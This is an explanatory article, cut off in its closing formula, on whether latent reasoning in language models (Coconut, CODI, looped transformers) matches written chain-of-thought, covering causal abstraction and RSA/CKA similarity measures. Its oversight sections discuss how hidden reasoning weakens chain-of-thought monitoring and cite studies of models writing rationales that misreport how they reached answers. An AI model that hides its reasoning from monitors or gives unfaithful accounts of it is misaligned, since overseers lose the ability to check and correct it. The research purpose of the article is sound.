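# Measuring whether hidden reasoning computes the same thing as written reasoning

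## Hidden and written reasoning in language models

A language model can reason by writing intermediate steps before its answer, or by carrying them out in internal vectors that never become text. Researchers usually build models that reason in vectors from models that write their reasoning, training them on written solutions. Some of the resulting models answer almost as accurately as models that write, but similar accuracy doesn't show that both follow the same steps. Checking that requires measurements inside both models. This matters in practice because the people who oversee AI systems now rely partly on reading the systems' written reasoning.

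### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current models, an embedding table turns each token into a vector, and the vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer updates it in two ways. Attention mixes in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network transforms the vector at its own position. The vector at a given layer and position is a hidden state. After the last layer, an output layer converts the final hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

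$$h_t = \text{Transformer}(e(x_1), \ldots, e(x_t)), \qquad p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t) = \text{softmax}(W h_t)$$

Here $e(x)$ is the embedding of token $x$, $h_t$ is the last layer's hidden state at position $t$, $W$ is the weight matrix of the output layer, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

A single pass through the model's layers has a fixed length, which limits how many dependent operations the model can perform before it must produce a token. Written chain-of-thought (CoT) overcomes this limit by feeding intermediate results back into the model's input. After a model writes "10 ÷ 5 = 2", for example, the next pass can start from the 2. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to writing on a scratchpad, and notes that the written steps are an incomplete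 record of the model's internal computation. Attention also gives later positions access to information from the hidden states at earlier ones, so a model that writes its steps still computes much that it doesn't write down. Comparing hidden with written reasoning therefore means comparing two internal processes, one of which also produces text.

A latent reasoner passes a vector forward instead of choosing a token. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a token carries about 15 bits, while a hidden state of 2,560 sixteen-bit numbers carries at most about 40,960. A trained model may use very little of that capacity.

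### Coconut: replacing written steps one at a time

Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, makes a small change to the ordinary loop. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, gave the model two modes. In language mode it generates tokens as usual. In latent mode it skips the output layer and the embedding table, and the last hidden state at one position becomes the input at the next. If $x_i$ is the marker that opens latent mode, the inputs up to position $t$ are

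$$[e(x_1), \ldots, e(x_i), h_i, h_{i+1}, \ldots, h_{t-1}]$$

and each $h$ in this list is a latent thought. A second marker closes latent mode, after which the model writes its answer. In most of their experiments Hao and colleagues simply fixed the number of latent thoughts in advance.

No one has example latent thoughts to train on, so Coconut starts from written solutions and removes them gradually. For a problem with the solution steps 10 ÷ 5 = 2, 2 × 2 = 4, and 6 × 4 = 24, the model first trains on the whole written chain. In the next stage, two latent thoughts replace "10 ÷ 5 = 2", and the model must still write the other two steps and the answer. The following stage has four latent thoughts and leaves only "6 × 4 = 24" in writing, and the one after that has six and no written steps. A last stage keeps the six latent thoughts and deletes any written steps that remain in longer solutions.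 The training loss counts only the text after the latent thoughts, but because the latent thoughts are differentiable vectors, the error signal flows back through them and shapes them.

Hao and colleagues note that this loss rewards whatever helps to predict the text that follows, so a latent thought need not encode the step it replaced. A latent thought that holds the value 2 would help, but so might a vector that encodes something else about the question.

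### CODI: a teacher and a student in the same weights

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) drops the gradual schedule and trains a single model on two tasks at once. In the teacher task, the model learns to write out the solution and the answer. In the student task, it receives only the question, produces six latent thoughts, feeding them back as Coconut does, and then answers. Each latent thought passes through a small extra network before it re-enters the model. Only the student task uses this network, and the two tasks share all other weights.

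A third term in the loss connects them:

$$L = a\,L_{\text{write}} + b\,L_{\text{answer}} + c\,D, \qquad D = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{l=1}^{M} \left\| \text{sg}[t_l] - s_l \right\|_1$$

The numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ weight the three terms. The first two terms are the usual penalties for assigning low probability to the correct text, one for the teacher's text and one for the student's answer. The third, the distillation loss $D$, uses only the colon in "The answer is:", the token immediately before the answer. At each of the $M$ layers, it adds up the absolute differences (an L1 distance) between the colon's hidden state in the teacher's run ($t_l$) and in the student's run ($s_l$), after scaling each layer by the spread of the teacher's values. The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, which means that training treats the teacher's hidden state as a fixed target, so this term only moves the student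 toward the teacher.

The colon's hidden state serves as the target because attention has by then gathered whatever the written steps contribute to the answer. Shen and colleagues argue that the written steps change this hidden state by a roughly additive shift, which the student can learn to reproduce. Their derivation leaves out the softmax inside attention, so it is more a motivation than a proof. They also delete the final written step from the teacher's text, because if "6 × 4 = 24" stayed in, the teacher could copy 24 straight to the colon and the target would hold little trace of the earlier steps. Including the final step lowered accuracy from 43.7% to 31.7%.

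Both groups tested their methods with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The last column gives the result for latent thoughts without the curriculum (Coconut) or without the distillation loss (CODI).

| Study | Writes its steps | Answers directly | Latent thoughts | Latent thoughts, no guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues (Coconut) | 42.9% | 16.5% | 34.1% | 14.4% |
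| Shen and colleagues (CODI) | 44.1% | 19.1% | 43.7% | 24.5% |

So the extra vectors do little by themselves, and nearly all of the benefit depends on guidance from written solutions. That makes it plausible that a latent reasoner inherits the steps of those solutions, but does not guarantee it. CODI's distillation loss specifies the state the student should reach at the colon, but contains no term for the six latent thoughts before it. A student could reach that state by computing 2 and then 4, or by some other method.

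### Looped layers and direct answers

Recurrent-depth models, also called looped transformers, do their hidden reasoning by running a middle block of layers repeatedly on its own output. Earlier layers first process the input, and the last layers produce a token. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a model of this kind, which they call a proof of concept, and found that more loops at run time greatly improved its results on reasoning tasks. The model needed no specially prepared solutions for training. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) reports that this model has 3.5 billion parameters, was trained on 800 billion tokens of text and uses up to 50 loops.

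Hidden and written steps are harder to compare in a recurrent-depth model than in Coconut or CODI. Coconut and CODI add one position to the sequence for each latent thought, so an investigator can ask whether the third latent thought matches the second written step. A recurrent-depth model adds computation at every position, including those where it is writing text, and its training does not pair individual loops with written steps.

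An ordinary model that answers without writing out its reasoning must do all its computation in its fixed stack of layers, without latent thoughts or loops. Any intermediate result it forms is held in the hidden states of the question or answer tokens.

### Choosing the explicit counterpart

Testing whether a latent reasoner computes "the same thing" as written reasoning requires choosing an explicit counterpart, the model or mode whose written reasoning serves as the comparison. This choice affects what a result can mean.

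CODI's own teacher mode is an obvious candidate for comparison with its hidden reasoning. Teacher and student share nearly all their weights, so their hidden states use the same coordinates and an investigator can subtract one from the other directly. However, training has already pushed those states to match at the colon, so agreement there shows that the distillation loss worked. An informative comparison has to rely on other positions or on behavior that the loss did not target.

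A separately fine-tuned text model avoids this circularity. The 44.1% in the table is for such a model, GPT-2 trained only to write solutions. But this model has different weights from the latent reasoner, and two networks can carry out the same steps in quite different coordinates. A gap between the two is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far apart two text models are when they differ only in their random training seed.

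The remaining option is to have the same model write out its reasoning. Ordinary and recurrent-depth models need only a prompt to do this. Coconut permits something close to it. When Hao and colleagues set the number of latent thoughts to zero at run time, the same weights wrote out the full chain. No loss term has trained the hidden states of the two runs to match, which is an advantage over CODI's teacher. But asking the model to write changes the task. A model may write out steps that it skips when it answers directly, and earlier work cited by Hao and colleagues found that a written chain can differ from the process that produced the answer.

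These choices can lead to different conclusions about the same latent reasoner. For example, CODI's student might closely resemble its teacher but barely resemble a separately trained text model, and both findings would be correct.

### Why equal accuracy does not settle the matter

CODI's score of 43.7%, against 44.1% for the model that reasons in writing, does not establish that the two models compute the same thing. The scores add up to less than 100%, so the models could in principle have solved entirely different problems. That is unlikely, and comparing their answers problem by problem would rule it out. But even identical answers on every problem would not show that the models reached them in the same way.

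A model can answer correctly without computing every step in the written solution. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) studied CODI on a task where the model receives numbers $x_1, x_2, x_3$ and must compute $s_2 = x_1 x_2 + 1$ and then $s_3 = s_2 x_3 + 1$, keeping only the remainder after division by 50 each time. The written solution states $s_2$ before $s_3$. But if $x_3$ is 10, the answer depends only on the remainder of $s_2$ after division by 5, so a model that never computes $s_2$ itself can be right every time. If $x_3$ is 0, the answer is 1 regardless of the other numbers. Liang and Pan point out that accuracy alone does not distinguish multi-step computation from shortcuts like these. Their measurements suggest that CODI follows the full sequence on short problems but not on longer ones.

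Coconut's results call for similar caution about crediting latent thoughts for a high score. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about chains of category membership, Coconut scored 97.0% and a model that wrote its steps scored 77.5%, but a model trained on the same curriculum without latent thoughts scored 95.5%. On GSM8K the equivalent model scored only 21.6%, so latent thoughts appear to matter much more for arithmetic than for these puzzles.

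Unequal accuracy also doesn't show whether hidden and written reasoning compute the same thing. With a larger base model, Llama-3.2-1B, CODI reached 55.6% on GSM8K, compared with 61.6% for written reasoning. The latent version could be following the same steps but making more mistakes.

### Oversight, and where hidden reasoning is in use

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), that one language model is commonly used to monitor another by reviewing its actions, its chain-of-thought or both. A monitor that reads the chain-of-thought has less evidence when the model reasons in vectors instead of text. If a latent reasoner were shown to compute what its explicit counterpart writes, overseers could run the counterpart and treat its text as a fair account of the hidden reasoning.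 If the two only agree on answers, the text describes a different process and could reassure overseers when the hidden reasoning has gone wrong.

Published latent reasoners in the style of Coconut and CODI remain small. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studied both designs on models of up to four billion parameters. In *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (October 2026), Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos reported that a one-billion-parameter latent reasoner of a different design reached 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning in a quarter of the time. They also observed that existing latent methods often learn shortcuts from the question.

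Recurrent depth, by contrast, seems to have reached a deployed product. On September 1, 2026, The Information reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had used the technique in GPT-6 Astra, which the company has since released to ChatGPT subscribers. Hashim recounts that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny the report and replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". That would mean the model still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems.

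凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, describes later tests in which Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any working. The problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. The architecture may not account for all of that gain. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reasoning without a written chain improves with some architectural changes and also as the underlying model gets better at predicting text. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale. For a model like Astra, the most readily available written comparison is the same model prompted to write out its reasoning. Comparing hidden states requires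 access to the model's internals, which outside researchers do not usually have.

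## What "computing the same thing" can mean

Hidden and written reasoning could "compute the same thing" in at least five senses. The two processes might give the same answers, hold the same information, form the same intermediate results, make those results depend on one another in the same way, or arrange their hidden states in the same geometry. Each claim needs its own evidence, and one can be true of a latent reasoner while another is false. The arithmetic task that Liang and Pan used to study CODI is small enough to show how this can happen.

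### Two routes to 29

For any number of inputs, the task starts from $s_1 = x_1$ and repeats one update, where "mod 50" stands for keeping the remainder:

$$s_t = s_{t-1} \cdot x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

For the inputs 3, 4 and 6, the written solution computes 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 and then 13 × 6 + 1 = 79, which leaves 29. Substituting the first update into the second gives a closed form:

$$s_3 = x_1 x_2 x_3 + x_3 + 1 \pmod{50}$$

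A model could evaluate this formula from the right by computing 4 × 6 = 24 and 6 + 1 = 7, and then 3 × 24 + 7 = 79, which again leaves 29. This route produces 24 and 7 instead of the written solution's 13. A model that multiplied from the left would compute 3 × 4 = 12, which is 1 less than 13. Whether this model "has" the written intermediate result depends on how much transformation the comparison allows.

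### Five claims and how they relate

Two processes give the same answers if they return the same output for every input in an agreed set. The two routes do so for all 125,000 triples of whole numbers from 0 to 49, because they are algebraically equivalent. Trained models have no such guarantee, and on open-ended tasks we can check only a sample of inputs.

A hidden state holds information about $s_2$ if some function recovers $s_2$ from it for every input. This is a weak condition, because a state that only stores 3 and 4 satisfies it if the recovering function does the multiplication. A state can even hold information about an intermediate result after the model has reached the answer without computing that result. Liang and Pan prove that an update is reversible exactly when $x_t$ and the modulus share no factor. If the last input is 7 instead of 6, the answer is 42. Multiplying by 43 undoes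 multiplication by 7, since 7 × 43 = 301 leaves a remainder of 1 modulo 50, and (42 − 1) × 43 leaves 13. A model that used the closed form and still stores 42 and 7 therefore holds full information about 13 without having computed it.

A network forms an intermediate result if it represents 13 itself before producing the answer, not just the numbers needed to compute 13. Researchers usually test this by limiting the kind of function used to recover 13 from the network. If a linear function can recover it, the network has probably already done the arithmetic, because a linear function cannot multiply two stored numbers.

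A network might store 13 in one part of a hidden state and 24 and 7 in another, then compute its answer from 24 and 7 without using 13. In the written solution, replacing 13 with 21 should give 21 × 6 + 1 = 127, which leaves 27 as the answer. This network would still answer 29. The claim of same causal dependence rules it out because each intermediate result must depend on earlier values and affect later ones as it does in the written solution.

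Two processes have the same geometry if, over many inputs, the distance between each pair of hidden states in one is proportional to the corresponding distance in the other. Two networks can both follow the written route and still have different geometry. One might place the 50 possible values of $s_2$ along a line, with 0 and 49 at opposite ends, while the other places them around a circle, where 0 and 49 are neighbors. Networks that take different routes can also have the same geometry. If two networks both use the circle, but one stores every value shifted by one place, such as 12 where the other stores 13, the distances are the same in both. Matching geometry also doesn't show that both networks use what they store, because a network that ignores its 13 can have the same distances at that layer as one that relies on it.

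| Claim | What it requires for the inputs 3, 4 and 6 | What else it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Same answers | Both processes return 29 | None of the other claims |
| Same information | Some function recovers 13 from each | None of the other claims |
| Same intermediate results | Both represent 13 before answering | Same information about 13 |
| Same causal dependence | Replacing 13 with 21 changes both answers to 27 | Same intermediate results and, if it holds for all inputs, same answers |
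| Same geometry | Distances to the states for other inputs match | Same information, if the match is exact |

The last guarantee holds because networks that match exactly must separate the same inputs. If two inputs produce the same hidden state in one network, the distance between their states is zero, and an exact match makes it zero in the other network too. Measured similarity is never exact, and an approximate match can miss a small difference that encodes the value of interest.

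### Older versions of the question

Cognitive scientists faced a similar problem when they compared computer programs with human thinking. David Marr's *Vision* (1982) separates three levels: the function a system computes, the representations and algorithm it uses, and the physical machinery. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) places the search for algorithms inside neural networks at Marr's middle level, between observable behavior and the raw weights.

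Zenon Pylyshyn made a related distinction in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. The two routes to 29 are weakly but not strongly equivalent. The requirement of the same basic operations is hard to apply to language models, because one network might look up 13 × 6 + 1 in a single layer while another computes it through many smaller operations. The written solution lists only 13 and 29, so comparing a network with it does not show how the network gets from one to the other.

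### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a formal theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. It treats both as causal models, meaning sets of variables with rules for computing each one from others. The variables are $s_2$, $s_3$ and the three inputs for the written route, and the activations for the network. An intervention fixes a variable's value, overriding its rule.

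Two maps connect the models. The map $\tau$ translates a state of the network into values for the algorithm's variables, and $\omega$ translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. As Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain, the two models agree if every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers satisfies

$$\tau(\text{Run}(N_i)) = \text{Run}(A_{\omega(i)})$$

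Here $N_i$ is the network under intervention $i$, $A_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm under the translated intervention, and Run gives the final values of all variables. Running the altered network and then translating the result must give the same values as translating the alteration and then running the algorithm under it.

On the modulo-50 task, an investigator could run the network on 5, 4 and 6, where $s_2$ is 21, and copy the part of the hidden state that $\tau$ maps to $s_2$ into a run on 3, 4 and 6. The algorithm then predicts 27, so the network passes the test if it answers 27. This is an interchange intervention, and the interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network gives the predicted answer. To compare a latent reasoner with its explicit counterpart, researchers can test the same algorithm against both. If both models pass, they share that algorithm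 at its level of detail, even if their hidden states use different coordinates.

The definition has to allow some translation, because trained networks rarely assign a variable to its own set of neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a network that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results. Earlier work found no grouping of individual neurons that fit this algorithm, but rotating a hidden layer's coordinates revealed the variables.

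More flexible translations can make a system appear to take steps it doesn't take. The same paper describes a circuit that compares the left pair, then computes the final answer directly from all four objects without comparing the right pair separately. But the left result and the final answer together determine the right result, much as 42 and 7 determined 13. A sufficiently flexible translation therefore counts this circuit as implementing the algorithm that compares the two pairs separately.

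### The objection that any network matches any algorithm

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that this problem is general. If the map can be any reversible function of each layer's hidden state, then under certain assumptions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The set of possible inputs must be countable, and different inputs must never share a hidden state at any layer. At every layer, each possible output must be reachable from some hidden state. The network must also be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps into its layers in order. Sutter and colleagues argue that real language models roughly meet these conditions.

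The assumptions suggest why the result holds. Since a hidden state identifies its input, a complicated map can recover the input, run the algorithm itself and label the outcome $s_2$. When the experiment changes $s_2$, the map can produce a hidden state that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. A network that computed 24 and 7 would pass as one that computed 13, because the map would do the missing arithmetic.

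Such maps have been proved to exist, and experiments show that they can also be learned. On the task with two pairs of objects, which has a yes-or-no answer, Sutter and colleagues reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on a network with random weights. They also tested language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct continuation is "Juana". With a flexible map, an algorithm for this task fit randomly initialized models of every size perfectly, although these models could not do the task at all. With linear maps, by contrast, accuracy in the largest model rose during training roughly as the model learned the task.

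Philosophers raised a cruder form of this objection decades earlier. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if implementing a computation only requires some mapping from physical states to computational ones, then almost any object implements almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the mapping must also preserve cause and effect among the parts. The result of Sutter and colleagues is harder to answer because their maps already satisfy a similar causal condition.

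The usual reply is to restrict the maps. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps when there is reason to think a network encodes the relevant values linearly, and otherwise explicitly trading off a map's complexity against its accuracy. Geiger and colleagues (2025) accept the unrestricted notion as a minimal definition of implementation but deny that it explains much. They think a useful explanation predicts what the system will do on new inputs, which requires a map that follows how the network encodes values. They consider linear maps a reasonable choice partly because later layers can easily use linearly encoded information. But allowing only linear maps can miss real structure, since some small recurrent networks store sequences in a clearly nonlinear form.

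Testing a map on new material offers some protection, whatever its class. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy fell sharply. On the modulo-50 task, an investigator could fit the map on some pairs of $x_1$ and $x_2$ and test it on others. A claim that two models share an algorithm still depends on which maps are permitted, so a fair comparison uses the same class of map for the latent reasoner and its counterpart.

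### The written text and the model that writes it

Hidden reasoning can be compared with either the steps in the written text or the internal computation of the model that writes them. A model might reach 29 through the closed form while reading the question, then write "13, 29" because its training examples look like that. A latent reasoner that forms 13 would match only this model's text, and one that forms 24 and 7 would match only its computation.

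Models sometimes write reasoning that misreports how they reached an answer. *Reasoning Theater*, a paper from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, cites several studies in which models gave plausible rationales that did not reflect the real causes of their decisions. Its experiments used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a chosen value from hidden states, to predict the final answers of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, at each point in their written reasoning. The experiments also had another language model guess the answer from the text so far.

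On easier questions that mostly test recall, the probes often identified the answer from the start, well before the text revealed it. On harder science questions, the probes and the text-reading model both started with low accuracy and improved together. The results also depended heavily on the type of probe. On the recall questions, probes that combined hidden states from many positions averaged 88% accuracy, while linear probes on single positions reached at most 32%, against 25% for guessing. An investigator using only the linear probes would have concluded that the hidden states contained almost no information about the answer.

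Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, found no sign that models work out the answers to multi-step arithmetic before they start writing. They gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2" and trained linear probes to read each variable's value at each position. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe for A was right 18.1% of the time before writing began and 100% of the time at some point during it. All nine models they tested on a similar problem with two calculations showed the same pattern. Replacing hidden states at the written steps could change the final answer, but replacing those at the question could not. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning faithfully reflects the computation. Their evidence comes from single-digit arithmetic, with worked examples in the prompt that showed the models what to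 write, so the conclusion may not hold for freer reasoning.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, found an intermediate case. On the hardest multiple-choice logic puzzles they tested, a probe on a pretrained model identified the right answer 37% of the time before the model wrote anything, compared with 22% for always guessing the most common answer. Further training greatly improved the written answers but usually raised the probe's accuracy before writing by less than five percentage points. The hidden states moved toward the right answer as the model wrote. Experiments that varied the text showed that its meaning caused most of that movement and that extra computation alone was not enough.

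These results suggest that the gap between the two targets depends on the task. When a model can answer in a single pass, its text may describe steps that play no part in the answer, in which case a latent reasoner cannot match both the text and the writer's computation. The text and the writer's hidden states seem to correspond more closely when the task needs several dependent steps.

Wang (2026), in the position paper *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should treat hidden states as the main object of study by default. The paper considers three explanations for why intermediate steps help: the hidden states might carry the reasoning, with the text as a partial report; the text itself might carry it; or the extra computation might help regardless of its form, as when meaningless filler tokens preserve much of the benefit on some tasks. Wang finds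 the most support for the first, partly because intervening on hidden states can improve reasoning without any written chain. Wang also concedes that many studies changed the text, the hidden states and the amount of computation together, and that text can be essential in some settings, such as when an external program executes the written steps.

Zhang and colleagues found that meaning matters more than added computation, which is evidence against the third explanation. Their finding also suggests that the text does more than report the computation, though Wang's view allows written steps to influence hidden states. The right target for comparison still depends on the purpose. Oversight through written steps requires hidden reasoning to match the text, while testing whether latent training preserved the original model's method requires a match with that model's computation.

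### When no written counterpart need exist

Latent reasoners may also use methods that no written solution of similar length uses. Zhu and colleagues note in their survey that hidden reasoning can follow paths with no natural expression in language. Theoretical work has formalized two versions of this idea.

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) represents a problem as a graph in which each node is an operation and arrows show which results it needs. The graph's depth is the length of its longest chain of dependent operations. A model that writes its steps can evaluate the graph one node at a time, so the number of steps is proportional to the number of nodes. A latent reasoner of the Coconut or looped type can evaluate all the nodes at the same depth together, so its number of iterations grows only with the graph's depth.

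Parallel evaluation can produce different intermediate results. In the modulo-50 task, the updates for 4 and 6 can be combined into a single update, "multiply by 24 and add 7", without knowing $x_1$. With eight updates, a model could combine them into four pairs in the first round, two groups of four in the second, and a single update in the third. Applying that update to $x_1$ gives the answer without computing most of the running values $s_2, s_3, \ldots$. A written solution could list the combined updates too, but it would have to write them one after another.

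Xu and Sato ran a similar experiment in which models had to combine a sequence of 64 elements of a mathematical group. The order of the elements matters, but any neighbors can be merged first. A looped transformer failed with four loops and scored 100% with six, the number of rounds needed to merge 64 elements in pairs. A model that wrote out its steps failed with 16 written steps and scored 100% with 32.

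Their theorems extend this to whole classes of problems. The class $\text{TC}^k$ contains the problems that circuits of simple logic gates can solve when the number of gates grows polynomially with the input size $n$ and the depth grows as $\log^k n$. With about $\log^k n$ iterations, and numbers stored to a precision that grows with $\log n$, latent reasoners can solve exactly the problems in $\text{TC}^k$. With the same number of written steps, a model can solve only problems in $\text{TC}^{k-1}$. If these classes differ, as complexity theorists generally assume, some problems can be solved in about $\log^k n$ latent iterations but not in a comparable number of written steps.

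Written reasoning has the advantage of randomness. The model samples its tokens at random, so it can run randomized algorithms, such as estimating how many solutions a logical formula has by trying random cases. The latent reasoners in this analysis make no random choices between output tokens. Under another standard assumption, they cannot match written reasoning on some approximate counting problems even with polynomially many iterations, so some written procedures have no latent counterpart either.

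These results show what suitably built models can do, but training may not find such solutions. The proofs allow a different and larger model for each input size, and one latent iteration can involve far more arithmetic than one written step. The experiments used looped transformers because Xu and Sato found them easier to train than Coconut. Earlier work showed that a looped model can reproduce deterministic written reasoning in as many iterations as there are written steps. A latent reasoner may therefore follow the written steps, but its architecture does not require it to.

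The other theoretical argument concerns search. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of latent reasoning in chess, points out that a latent thought never commits to a single token and could in principle represent several next steps at once. Zhu and Hao (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, worked this out for deciding whether one node in a graph can be reached from another. Suppose the start connects to B and C, B connects to D, and C connects to E. In their construction, one latent thought encodes B and C together, and the next extends the search to D and E. A written chain has to choose a branch, such as B then D, and may need to go back to C if that fails.

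Zhu and Hao report that training produced this kind of superposition without explicit instruction to explore several paths. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation based on a simplified two-layer transformer. The strength with which this model favors locally matching connections stays bounded during training, which keeps it from settling too firmly on one branch. Both analyses concern graph search, so measurements are needed to tell whether larger latent reasoners keep several branches open on other tasks.

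A latent reasoner that searched this way could fail a test for the written intermediate results even though it skipped no steps. If the written solution goes from B to D, a test that expects only B in the first latent thought would count C as an error. The appropriate algorithm to test for has the set of reached nodes as its variable, and causal abstraction can test it in the same way. For example, removing C from the set should stop the model from reaching E but not D.

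## Comparing the geometry of hidden states: RSA and CKA

"Same geometry" is the easiest of the previous section's five claims to test. An investigator runs the same problems through a latent reasoner and its explicit counterpart, records hidden states from both, and computes a similarity score, without training a probe or altering a run. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) are perhaps the two most popular ways to compute the score.

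### Why coordinates do not line up

The coordinate-by-coordinate difference between hidden states from two separately trained networks means little, because training does not tie a coordinate to a particular role. In the simplest case, the next layer multiplies a hidden state $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. If we rotate every hidden state with a matrix $U$ and replace $W$ with $U^{-1}W$, then $(xU)(U^{-1}W) = xW$, so the network's output stays the same even though the coordinates of its hidden states have changed.

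Subtracting hidden states can mislead even when their coordinates correspond, as they do for CODI's teacher and student. Switching to latent mode might shift every hidden state by the same amount, which would obscure the differences between problems. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, plotted latent thoughts alongside hidden states from an equivalent model that wrote its steps. The two sets of points were separate until a fitted linear map moved one onto the other. The gap between them doesn't show whether the states vary in the same way from one problem to the next.

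Fitting such a map is one solution, but *Representational geometry*, a review of these methods in neuroscience, notes that it can be difficult and generally requires a separate data set. RSA and CKA need no map because they compare relations between problems instead of the hidden states themselves.

### RSA: correlating two tables of distances

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, introduced the method to relate brain recordings to computational models, where no spot in a brain scan corresponds to a particular unit of the model. For each system separately, the investigator measures how far apart every pair of inputs lies and enters the results in a table. With $n$ problems the table has $n$ rows and $n$ columns, is symmetric, and has zeros on its diagonal. Both tables have the same size even if one system has ten times as many coordinates as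 the other. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two systems' hidden states for problem $i$, and $d$ is a measure of distance, then

$$D^X_{ij} = d(x_i, x_j), \qquad D^Y_{ij} = d(y_i, y_j), \qquad \text{RSA} = \text{corr}\left(D^X_{ij},\, D^Y_{ij}\right) \text{ over all pairs } i < j$$

One of the previous section's two networks arranges the values of $s_2$ along a line, and the other arranges them around a circle. The entry for 0 and 49 is the largest in the first network's table and among the smallest in the second's, and such disagreements lower the correlation.

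RSA can be run with different distances and correlations. According to a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, the original version measured the distance between two activity patterns as 1 minus their Pearson correlation, and compared the tables by Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order of the entries. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies this version to language models, comparing hidden states from intact and corrupted chains of written reasoning. Other researchers use squared Euclidean distances.

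The choice of distance determines whether rotating a network's coordinates can change its RSA score. Rotation leaves Euclidean distances unchanged, but it can change the Pearson correlation between two hidden states, because computing that correlation subtracts the average of each state's coordinates, and rotation alters that average. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, identify this sensitivity as the main practical difference between correlation-based RSA and CKA.

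### Linear CKA: comparing centered similarities

CKA starts from similarities instead of distances. Let the matrix $X$ hold the explicit run's hidden states, with one row per problem and one column per coordinate, and let $Y$ hold the latent run's. Centering subtracts each column's mean, so that every row records how a problem's hidden state differs from the average one. The similarity tables are then

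$$K = XX^\top, \qquad L = YY^\top$$

The entry $K_{ij}$ is the dot product of rows $i$ and $j$. It is positive if the two problems differ from the average in similar directions and negative if they differ in opposite ones.

To see how far the tables agree, multiply their matching entries and add up the products. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, point out that this sum has a second reading:

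$$\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij} = \text{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top) = \| Y^\top X \|_F^2$$

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and $\| \cdot \|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Each entry of $Y^\top X$ is proportional to the covariance between one coordinate of the latent run and one of the explicit run. Agreement about which problems are alike therefore equals the total squared covariance between the two sets of coordinates. The sum grows with the size of the activations, so CKA divides by the size of each table:

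$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\| Y^\top X \|_F^2}{\| X^\top X \|_F \, \| Y^\top Y \|_F}$$

The result is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers. It is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if no coordinate of one run covaries with any coordinate of the other. Nonlinear versions replace the dot product with another similarity function, or kernel. Kornblith and colleagues found that these gave similar results to the linear version in most experiments.

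Three kinds of change leave the score alone. Rotating or reflecting $X$ does not affect $XX^\top$, multiplying $X$ by a constant cancels in the division, and centering removes any constant shift. Stretching one direction more than another does change the score, and a second form of the formula shows by how much:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i \mu_j \, (u_i \cdot w_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} \, \sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}$$

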